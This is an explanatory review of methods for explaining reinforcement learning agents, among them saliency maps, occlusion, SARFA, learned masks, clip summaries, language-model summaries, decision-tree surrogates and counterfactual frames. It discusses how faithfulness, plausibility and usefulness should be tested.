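# Explanation methods for reinforcement learning agents, and what tests on vision and language models say about them

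## Agents, classifiers and what it means to test an explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It might be a program playing a video game, a controller in a cooling plant or a robot carrying boxes. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Most agents today run on neural networks, and nobody can tell why an agent chose an action just by looking at the network's weights.

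Researchers explain agents' behavior in many formats. A heatmap over the agent's camera image marks the regions that mattered for an action. A summary shows a few short clips instead of hours of play. Counterfactual states show how the scene would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise. Researchers also use probes to look for concepts in the network's activations. Agents built on language models write out reasoning before they act.

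*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, many of which apply methods first designed to explain classifiers. Recent frameworks for evaluating explanations are also mainly suited to supervised models with static inputs, and to explanations that score input features, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026). Whether test results from supervised models hold for agents depends on how the two differ.

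### A classifier and an agent

An image classifier takes one image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "lorry". It learns from images that people have already labelled correctly, which is called supervised learning. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the thing to explain as just one number, the model's score for one class on one input. The explanation divides that score among the input's features.

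An agent has more moving parts. At each time step it observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training tries to raise the return, which is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step counts as 7.29.

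Chance can enter through the environment and through the policy, so the return varies from run to run, and researchers work with averages. The state-value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

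A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) interpret the advantage as how much more reward to expect from choosing action a than the policy expects in that state.

Equivalently, Q = V + A, so every Q-value combines two things that a person would want to keep separate. V is how good the situation is, and A is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour there. For example, a delivery robot choosing between two corridors might expect a return of 90 from the left and 88 from the right on a full battery, but 30 and 28 on a nearly empty one. The robot always takes the better corridor, so V is 90 in the first case and 30 in the second, while the advantages are 0 for left and −2 for right in both. The battery level changes every Q-value by 60 but doesn't affect which corridor the robot takes. An accurate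 heatmap for the Q-value of "left" will therefore highlight the battery gauge, but it would be wrong to conclude that the robot went left because of the battery. Classifier scores can also share a common offset, but that offset is meaningless, whereas people may well want V explained.

The ambiguity arises in practice because different agents' networks output different quantities. A deep Q-network, one common design, computes a Q-value for every action and chooses the action with the highest value, so Q-values are the easiest numbers to use for a heatmap. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, another common algorithm, compute action probabilities instead.

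Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, sort the possible targets of an explanation into behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (what follows from its actions, such as the reward it collects) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). For the delivery robot, these would be the left turn, the parcels that actually arrive, and the network's estimate of 90. The estimate can be wrong, so predictions and outcomes can differ. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit among features, often left its target unclear and never explained outcomes, which they think are perhaps what most distinguishes an agent from a supervised model.

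### What a sequence of decisions changes

A classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph, but when a robot takes the wrong corridor, every later state depends on that mistake. Changing an agent's input therefore has an immediate effect on its action and a delayed effect on where it ends up. A test on single frames measures only the immediate effect, and either effect can be large when the other is small. An agent may act differently for one frame and recover on the next with nothing lost, or a small change of course near the top of a staircase may determine the outcome of the whole run.

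Rewards also arrive late. A chess program may give up a piece for an attack that succeeds twenty moves later. The sacrifice is good because of a position that does not yet exist. A heatmap over the current board can mark the squares the decision depended on, but it can't show that future position.

An agent's actions also can't be sorted into right and wrong, as a classifier's outputs can. The tester has rewards instead, but the reward that follows an action depends on everything the agent did afterwards and on luck, and several actions may be equally good. This affects a very common way of scoring explanations. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, researchers remove the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall gives a higher fidelity score. Suppose a feature decides which of two equally good routes the agent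 takes, and removing it makes the agent switch routes. The return stays the same, so an explanation that singled out this feature scores zero, even though it was correct about why the agent chose its route.

Finally, a person watching an agent seldom cares about one frame. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone using explanations of single actions might have to review hundreds of them and could still miss the larger plan. They distinguish an agent's next action, its sub-goal for the next handful of actions, and its overall goal. Sub-goals seem like the natural unit for explaining long episodes, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's true sub-goal.

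Most research has gone to the two ends of this scale. Saulières counted 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. He suspects this pattern comes from work on classifiers, where nearly all methods explain either one decision or the whole model. That seems likely, because classifiers have no episodes to explain.

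### Faithful, plausible, useful

People who call an explanation "good" may mean different things. In the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that many papers conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. They treat usefulness, which is whether someone does a task better with the explanation than without it, as a separate question.

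A hypothetical warehouse cart brakes for pedestrians. During its training, people crossed only at strips of yellow paint, and its network learned to brake at the paint. One explanation method produces a heatmap that highlights the pedestrian, which convinces the shift supervisor but is false. A heatmap that highlighted the paint would look broken to the supervisor, but it would be faithful, and it would help an engineer find the fault before somebody crosses at an unpainted spot. The false heatmap can also be useful. If its highlight happens to be sharp when the cart is going to brake in time and blurred when it is not, a supervisor who takes over whenever it blurs will prevent accidents, even though the heatmap is always wrong about why the network brakes.

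Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar example with text, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. The highlights help users do better, but have nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that users' success at a task is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most that a judge will see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the accompanying explanation persuasive, and mistake it for the model's reasoning.

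If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, a test has to get at it indirectly, and every indirect test assumes something. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions under the existing ones, which they set out without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
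- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

Tests that erase the highest-ranked parts of the input rely on the last of these assumptions. All of the assumptions seem less likely to hold for agents than for classifiers. Two policies can take the same actions in every state they normally reach but act differently when something pushes them into other states. A rule as simple as "follow the ball" can produce opposite moves on two frames that differ by a few pixels. A network that computes the ball's speed from two successive frames uses information that neither frame contains alone, so the two frames' contributions are hardly independent.

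Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some inputs on which it departs from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for a graded measure that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, since a check that any explanation would pass provides no evidence.

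Simulatability is the degree to which someone with the explanation can predict what the model will do. It is hard to assign to one of these aims. Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as a way to measure fidelity when the explanation is not itself a model that can run. Gyevnar and Towers list it among tests of practical value to people, but caution that the next action may be easy to guess without the explanation. They also note that the test can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, since participants could read off the answer.

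Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, trace such disagreements to different ideas of what understanding is. In their view, researchers who collect satisfaction ratings assume that people understand if enough of them feel that they do. Those who measure fidelity equate understanding with having a simpler model that gives similar results, and those who run simulatability tests equate it with prediction. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues propose that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks.

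### The available evidence

Evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of work. Some researchers start from conditions that an attribution (a score for each part of the input) should meet, and prove what a method can and cannot guarantee. Randomization tests replace the network's learned weights with random ones and check that the explanation changes. Removal tests take away the input that the explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the output. In a closed-loop test, the experimenter changes something and lets the agent keep acting, so that the effects spread through later states. Other experimenters build a model or task for which they already know the right explanation, and check whether a method finds it. Researchers also alter activations inside the network to test whether a representation named in an explanation drives the behaviour. Finally, they run studies in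 which people rate explanations, which measures plausibility, or use them in a task, which measures usefulness.

These share no common standard. Saulières searched for work up to 2024 and placed 238 papers squarely within explainable reinforcement learning. Only 55 of them compare their explanations with those of another method for agents, and only 55 include a user study. He also finds no unified way to compare methods and no agreement on how to classify them. Gyevnar and Towers report that researchers overwhelmingly prefer measures of fidelity and performance. Studies that involve people commonly ask participants for their impressions, such as how comprehensible an explanation seems, and then claim success without testing the explanation on its intended audience and purpose.

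Rachum and colleagues have proposed a shared test for explanation methods. They would give deliberately broken agents to a language model that writes code, provide it with one explanation method at a time, and score each method by how well the repaired agent performs. A control condition without any explanation method would show whether the methods add anything to ordinary debugging. The proposal, published in August 2026, included a design and hypotheses but no results.

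Research on supervised models has not settled on a standard for testing explanations either. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. They trace many such disputes to choices that users of the methods rarely see, such as what counts as a feature's absence.

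## Methods that mark the important parts of the input

When the input is an image, researchers draw the attribution scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. To use a classifier's attribution method on an agent, they replace the class score with one of the agent's outputs, such as a Q-value or the probability of an action, and change nothing else.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) distinguishes three ways to get the scores. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Relevance methods divide the output among the neurons that produced it, working back layer by layer to the pixels. Perturbation methods change part of the image, run the network again and compare the outputs. Perturbation methods work on any agent because they need only inputs and outputs, while the other two need access to the network's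 weights.

### Working backwards through the network

The gradient method of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, starts from a simple case. If a classifier's score for "dog" were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel mattered. Real networks are far from linear, but very close to any one image I₀ a weighted sum approximates the score S:

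S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w measures how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. It holds one number per pixel, or three if the image has red, green and blue channels. Back-propagation, the algorithm that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, computes all of these numbers in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values, keep the largest for each pixel, and draw the result as a map.

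They also used their maps to locate objects in an image-recognition contest. Their network, trained only on labels for whole images, had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for a winner trained on object locations. The bright pixels therefore tend to lie on or near the object. But the contest compared the maps with where people see objects, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

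Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same calculation to agents that play Atari video games. Their network splits partway through into two streams, one estimating the state-value V and the other the advantage A of every action, then combines them into Q-values. They could therefore draw one map for how good the situation was, from |∂V/∂s|, and another for the choice of action, from |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage.

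In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank while the road ahead was clear, and lit up when a car was directly in front and steering mattered. Wang and colleagues show only two frames, so this is more an illustration than a finding, but it is a good illustration because the two maps of the same network differ just as V and A should.

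The two streams do not cleanly separate value from advantage. Adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every advantage leaves all the Q-values the same, so training cannot determine V. Wang and colleagues solved this by having the network subtract the average advantage. V then equals the plain average of the Q-values over all actions, including actions the agent would never take.

Gradient maps of agents are often hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the fact that the pixel change that moves the output fastest is usually one that no real game frame would contain. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the noise in the map by averaging the gradients for copies of the image, each with small random changes added.

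Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it divides up the output's value instead of measuring sensitivity. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. Each neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ and passes it down to the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to a coefficient qᵢⱼ:

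Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The index k in the denominator runs over all neurons that feed into j. The shares add up to neuron j's relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output.

The choice of coefficients can change the explanation. For example, suppose a neuron with relevance 10 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three neurons below it. One common rule ignores negative contributions and passes down 7.5, 2.5 and 0. Another doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones, which gives 15, 5 and −10. Both sets add up to 10, but the third neuron is irrelevant under the first rule and counts against the output under the second. Beylier and colleagues used the first rule for video games, where pixel values are never negative, and the second for a simulated arm, where inputs can be negative. For the layer next to the pixels, they used a third rule, which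 divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone, so that even a black pixel with the value 0 can receive some.

### Hiding parts of the input

Perturbation methods change parts of the input and measure how the output changes, so they don't need gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

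Huber and colleagues use this method, occlusion, on agents that output Q-values. Let I be the original frame, I′ the same frame with one patch hidden, and q the Q-value of the action that the agent chose on the original frame. Every pixel in the patch then gets the score

q(I) − q(I′)

The colour of the patch matters, because a grey square is itself something to see. It adds edges and a colour that were not in the picture, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that it might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They blur the area instead:

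I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

Here B is a blurred copy of the whole frame, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and M is a mask whose values are highest at the chosen location and fade to 0 around it. Far from that location, the frame doesn't change. If the location is on the ball in the game Pong, the ball blurs, and the agent has less information about exactly where it is.

Greydanus and colleagues studied actor-critic agents, whose networks have two kinds of output. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the state-value. Each gets its own map:

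- Policy score: ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²
- Value score: ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

In the policy score, π stands for the logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into probabilities at the last step. The double bars mean that the changes in all the logits are squared and added up. The procedure computes the score at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarges the result to the size of the frame.

Greydanus and colleagues used these maps to make specific claims about the agents' strategies. In Pong, the agent won most points with a shot that its opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, the map was bright on its paddle and almost dark on the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the critic's map suddenly lit up at the far left of the wall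 when the agent began to dig a tunnel there, and stayed lit for about 70 frames.

The Pong result can also be read another way, because the agent's network kept a memory of earlier frames and the blur affected only the latest one. A dark spot over the ball might mean that the agent did not need the ball, or only that it could work out the ball's position from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters and treat their maps as showing what the agent takes from the current frame. This problem does not arise with a classifier that sees each photograph once.

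Iyer and colleagues (2018) hide whole objects instead, as described in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025). They find the objects in the frame, replace each one with a constant grey, and score it by the change in the chosen action's Q-value, using the same formula as occlusion. The score keeps the sign of the change, so a person can tell helpful objects from harmful ones. For example, hiding an enemy might raise the Q-value and give the enemy a negative score. The formulas of Greydanus and colleagues square the differences, which removes this information.

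Hiding one thing at a time can miss information that appears twice. If a game shows the number of remaining lives in two corners, hiding either corner may change nothing, and both get a score of zero. RISE and LIME, two methods from work on classifiers, hide many parts at once. RISE generates N random masks by switching each cell of a coarse grid on with probability p and smoothing the grid up to the size of the image. The score of a pixel λ is

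S(λ) = (1/pN) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

This is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left the pixel visible.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are small regions of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out different combinations of them and records the agent's output each time. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, that predicts the output from which superpixels were visible, and uses each superpixel's weight as its score. All the pixels in a superpixel share one score, so if the ball and part of the background are in the same superpixel, the map cannot show which of them affected the output.

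All of these methods have settings, such as the size and colour of the patch or the number of masks. Huber and colleagues note that researchers often adjust them by hand until the maps look reasonable. That selects for plausible maps before anyone has tested whether they are faithful.

### The value of the state or the choice of action

A small example shows how much the formula matters. An agent with Q-values (2, 1, 0) for its three actions takes action 1. Hiding patch A changes the Q-values to (1, 0, −1), while hiding patch B changes them to (1, 1, 0).

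Occlusion measures only the change in the chosen action's Q-value. Hiding either patch lowers that value from 2 to 1, so A and B each score 1. If RISE and LIME explain the same Q-value, they cannot separate the two patches either, because A and B have the same effect on it.

The policy score of Greydanus and colleagues uses all three actions. Their formula takes logits, but Huber and colleagues also apply it to agents with Q-values, so this example uses Q-values. Hiding A changes every Q-value by 1, which gives a score of ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. Hiding B changes only the first Q-value, which gives ½(1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5. By this score, patch A looks three times as important as patch B.

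But hiding patch A doesn't change the agent's decision. All three Q-values fall by the same amount, so action 1 still leads action 2 by 1 and action 3 by 2. Patch A indicates how good the agent's situation is, like the delivery robot's battery gauge. Patch B gives action 1 its lead over action 2, and hiding it leaves the two tied. B therefore explains the choice of action 1 better than A does. The same would be true with real logits, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

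In practice the imbalance can be much larger. Wang and colleagues report that in the submarine game Seaquest, one trained agent's average state-value was about 15, while the average gap between the Q-values of its best and second-best actions was about 0.04. If hiding an object changes the state-value by 1%, every Q-value moves by about 0.15, nearly four times that gap. In an occlusion map, that object would appear much brighter than the one that determined the action.

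*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called SARFA to deal with this. One of its examples is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but the earlier formulas mark it as important because removing it makes every white move worse.

SARFA makes two comparisons. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total:

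P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share when part of the state is hidden. If hiding that part lowers the value of every action equally, the shares don't change, so Δp is 0.

The other comparison leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the remaining ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far their shares have shifted, and is 0 if they have not. SARFA turns this into a similarity between 0 and 1 and takes the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

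K = 1/(1 + KL)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low when either quantity is low, so a part of the state should score highly only if hiding it reduces the agent's preference for the chosen action and barely changes how the other actions compare with each other.

For patch A, Δp is 0, so the score is 0. For patch B, action 1's share falls from 0.665 to 0.422, so Δp is 0.243. Actions 2 and 3 keep their Q-values of 1 and 0, so KL is 0 and K is 1. The score is 2 × 0.243/1.243, or about 0.39.

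| Hidden patch | New Q-values | Occlusion | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

An appendix by Huber and colleagues gives K as the KL divergence instead of 1/(1 + KL). That formula would make both K and the score 0 for patch B, which is the opposite of what SARFA is meant to do. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but implementations should use the definition from Puri and colleagues.

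In the same chess position, removing a black pawn would make a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the move that Stockfish played. Puri and colleagues say that the pawn is irrelevant and that SARFA should not highlight it. A person who asks why Stockfish played this move and not the other one might disagree, since the pawn is a reason against the other move.

The formula does not fully achieve what they intended either. If hiding a patch C changed the Q-values from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0), the chosen action's value would stay at 2, but its share would still fall to 0.26 because action 2 has overtaken it. KL is only about 0.17, so K stays at 0.85, and C scores about 0.55, more than patch B. If an agent has just two actions, only one remains after leaving out the chosen one, so K is always 1 and the second comparison has no effect. SARFA reliably removes features that shift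 all the Q-values together, but it is less reliable at removing features that matter only to the alternatives.

Huber and colleagues saw the difference between value and choice in maps for Atari agents. The methods they tried other than SARFA regularly highlighted the score display, which is a good clue to how well the game is going. The SARFA maps they inspected never marked it as relevant.

### Masks learned by a second network

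Zuo and colleagues object that these perturbation methods use fixed rules to choose what to hide and learn nothing from one frame to the next. Methods that hide one region at a time also ignore how features work together, so the agent may act differently when shown only the highlighted parts of a frame. Their alternative, VisionMask, trains a second network to produce the map.

The second network learns from frames and actions recorded from the trained agent, whose weights stay fixed. For each frame, the second network produces one mask per possible action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Each mask is used to make two altered frames. One keeps the marked pixels and replaces the rest with a background value, and the other does the reverse. The agent receives both frames, and its outputs determine how the second network's weights change.

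The training loss has four parts:

- With only the pixels marked for the chosen action visible, the agent should prefer that action to the others.
- The agent's logit for the chosen action should be higher under that action's mask than under the masks for other actions.
- With the marked pixels removed, the agent should have no preference, so its action probabilities should be as equal as possible.
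- The average value of a mask should be close to a small preset number. Without this part, the second network could satisfy the other conditions by marking the whole frame.

The method includes masks for other actions because an agent may rate its second-best action almost as highly as its best one. The parts of the input that support the alternatives are therefore worth learning from. A well-trained classifier, by contrast, usually gives scores near zero to the wrong labels.

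Once trained, the second network produces a map without testing hundreds of altered frames, but each agent needs its own second network. Zuo and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because the trained network uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. During training, however, gradients have to pass back through the agent's network, so the second network could not be trained on a remote agent that returns only its actions.

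The training goal also affects how to read the masks. The second network is trained to produce masked frames that make the agent choose the right action. These frames may look unlike anything in the game, and a mask could lead to the right action without marking what the agent used in the original frame. VisionMask should also do well on tests that show or remove the highlighted pixels, because its training task is very similar.

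### Following maps through training

People usually inspect maps for a few frames from a finished agent and interpret them informally. Beylier and colleagues turn the maps into measurements that they can follow through training. They use LRP to score each pixel's relevance, add up the scores within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average over 50 frames. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in the result must come from the agent's weights. They call the result an attention profile, but it is unrelated to the attention weights inside some networks.

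One study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn Q-values or the distribution of returns from a store of past experience. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust a policy directly from recent play. In Breakout, all the agents began by shifting relevance from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved much. Later in training, the bricks had about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar game scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

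Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them.

This test helps distinguish relevance to value from relevance to choice. Recolouring the bricks made the agents' play collapse, which shows that the look of the bricks affected their choices. High relevance on the bricks could not show this alone. The bricks still standing are the points still to be won, so a network that outputs Q-values could have high relevance on them just because they determine the value of the state. If the bricks affected only that value, recolouring them would have moved the Q-values up or down together, and the agents would have played as before.

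The four algorithms differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show why some agents relied on the bricks. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the store of past experience was the cause. They varied its size, with three agents for each size, and the bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% to about 60% as the store grew. DQN agents with smaller stores also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the store is probably only part of the cause.

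In another study, Beylier and colleagues built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball affected the reward, but agents trained on it still had some relevance on the second. When 20 agents from each version had to choose between the balls, they mostly chose the one with more relevance. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still sometimes played it. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change the preferences.

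A third study used a simulated muscle-driven arm that had to press the correct one of four coloured buttons. The agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, which made sense because the buttons never moved. For agents trained with moving buttons, the explanation method assigned more relevance to the buttons. This is the weakest of the three results because it partly compares agents that had learned their task with agents that had not. The moving version was so hard that agents trained on it scored about −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the others.

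The main patterns in the Atari and Pong studies also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of LRP. Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method partly because it puts more relevance on the objects. In their version of Pong, the other three methods put more than 60% of the relevance on the background. LRP maps are easier to read as a result, but choosing a method for this reason would count against one that correctly found an agent relying on the background. The profiles also require someone to define the objects beforehand, and they can hide relations between objects. If an agent used the distance between the ball and the paddle, its profile would show only relevance on each of the two objects.

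## Methods that describe behaviour over time

Heatmaps show what an agent used in particular frames, but not what it does in other situations or what outcomes it predicts for its actions. Explanations that address these questions usually combine a part that is accurate by construction, such as a recording of real play, with a part that needs testing, such as the choice of which recording to show.

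### Summaries made of clips

An hour of video may tell a viewer very little, for example if a self-driving car spends it stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, cut the video down to the moments when the choice of action matters most. They measure this by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values in a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The gap between Q-values is small at a city turning if the next turning is just as good, but larger at a motorway exit if missing it means a long detour. Raising or lowering all the Q-values by the same amount doesn't change the gap, so the delivery robot's junction scores 2 whether the robot's battery is full or nearly empty.

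The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance score I at every step. It keeps a running list of the five highest-scoring moments. Each moment becomes a 40-step clip that includes the 10 steps after it. The summary of a well-trained Pac-Man agent showed it escaping from ghosts and eating the power pellets that let it hunt them. A summary made from the opening moments of play did not show this skill.

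Important moments often look alike, so all five clips may show the same kind of escape. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new moment scores higher. This leaves room in the summary for moments that are less important but different.

The clips show what the agent really did, but their selection is less reliable because it uses the agent's own Q-values. A badly trained agent's Q-values may not reflect that a state is dangerous, and the summary would then leave out the mistakes that a viewer most needs to see. The formula also depends on the worst action, even if the agent would never take it. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50, a state scores 60, although the real choice is between two nearly equal actions. Amir and Amir acknowledge both problems. They also want summaries to convey how often each situation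 comes up, since people may give too much weight to one striking event.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents with deep networks and laid LRP heatmaps over the clips. The choice of clips helped people more than the heatmaps did. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) presents a method that shows an agent's behaviour in a more diverse set of states, because viewers may learn little from clips of ordinary play about how the agent will cope when conditions change. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that learn which time steps determined a run's reward.

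A researcher could summarise a classifier with a few photographs, but each photograph would be independent of the others, and a classifier doesn't estimate how much harm a wrong label would cause later.

### Summaries in words

People who watch clips of an agent still have to find the patterns in its behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find them. A rule-based program first turns every observation and action into text, such as the positions of nearby objects followed by "turn left". GPT-4 Turbo then receives the log of 50 episodes in a prompt and writes a summary. The summary's wording varies between attempts, so *SySLLM* generates ten summaries and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. Itakeeps the fifth closest to the average, because the closest summaries tended to be too general and the furthest too tied to particular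 cases.

One agent had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world, but could see only a 3 × 3 patch of it. According to its summary, the agent used a "right-wall method", moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning.

To test the summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own. They then judged the points that only the language model had made. With partial matches counted as half, the language model covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of its points. None of them accepted the language model's claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which Admoni and colleagues call a possible hallucination.

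Whether an agent checks for walls, the subject of that sentence, depends on what its network computes, so a log of observations and actions can't settle it. Other claims can be checked against a log. For example, another summary put an agent's usual episode length at 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. Only the log itself is accurate by construction, provided that the captions are right, so every sentence the language model adds needs a test.

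In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) describes a newer version that summarises long episodes in stages and merges several drafts into a consensus. Merging should remove claims that appear in one draft by chance, but not a mistake that all the drafts share. Admoni warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more fluent and abstract. A language model could summarise a classifier's outputs in much the same way, but there would be no strategy to describe.

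### Trees that imitate the network

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Researchers can train one to copy a network's behaviour and then read the tree instead of the network. Saulières counts 34 works that build such copies, called surrogate policies, and half of them use trees.

Recording a classifier's answers and fitting a decision tree to them is often enough to copy it. An agent is harder to copy, because one wrong move can take the tree into a state that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which lets the tree play and looks up the action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reached. It then adds these answers to the data, fits a new tree and repeats.

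VIPER also gives each state a weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a), so that training concentrates the tree's few questions on states where a wrong action could lose the most reward. If the network always takes its best action, V is the highest Q-value, and the weight equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. For a cart that has to balance a pole, one branch of the tree might be "if the pole leans right and is still falling, push right".

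If engineers deploy the decision tree in place of the network, it explains the agent's actions exactly, because the tree itself chooses them. As an explanation of the network, it is only an approximation, and the two can agree on almost every action and still differ on one that ends the run. Even a tree that always chose the same action as the network might reach it by different steps. Admoni and colleagues point out that a tree that copies the network more closely is usually harder to read, because it needs more branches. The branches must test named quantities, such as the angle of the pole, so an agent that receives only pixels needs another program to extract them first.

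### Frames in which the agent would act differently

The branches of a decision tree show which changes to the input would change the action. For agents that work from pixels, researchers instead generate a frame that is as close as possible to the real one but would make the agent act differently. Saulières notes that such counterfactual explanations are still rare in reinforcement learning.

Searching directly over pixels works poorly because changes too small for a person to notice can alter a network's output. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) instead search a compressed version of the agent's internal activations for a nearby point where the agent's final layers select a different action. A generator network then produces a matching frame.

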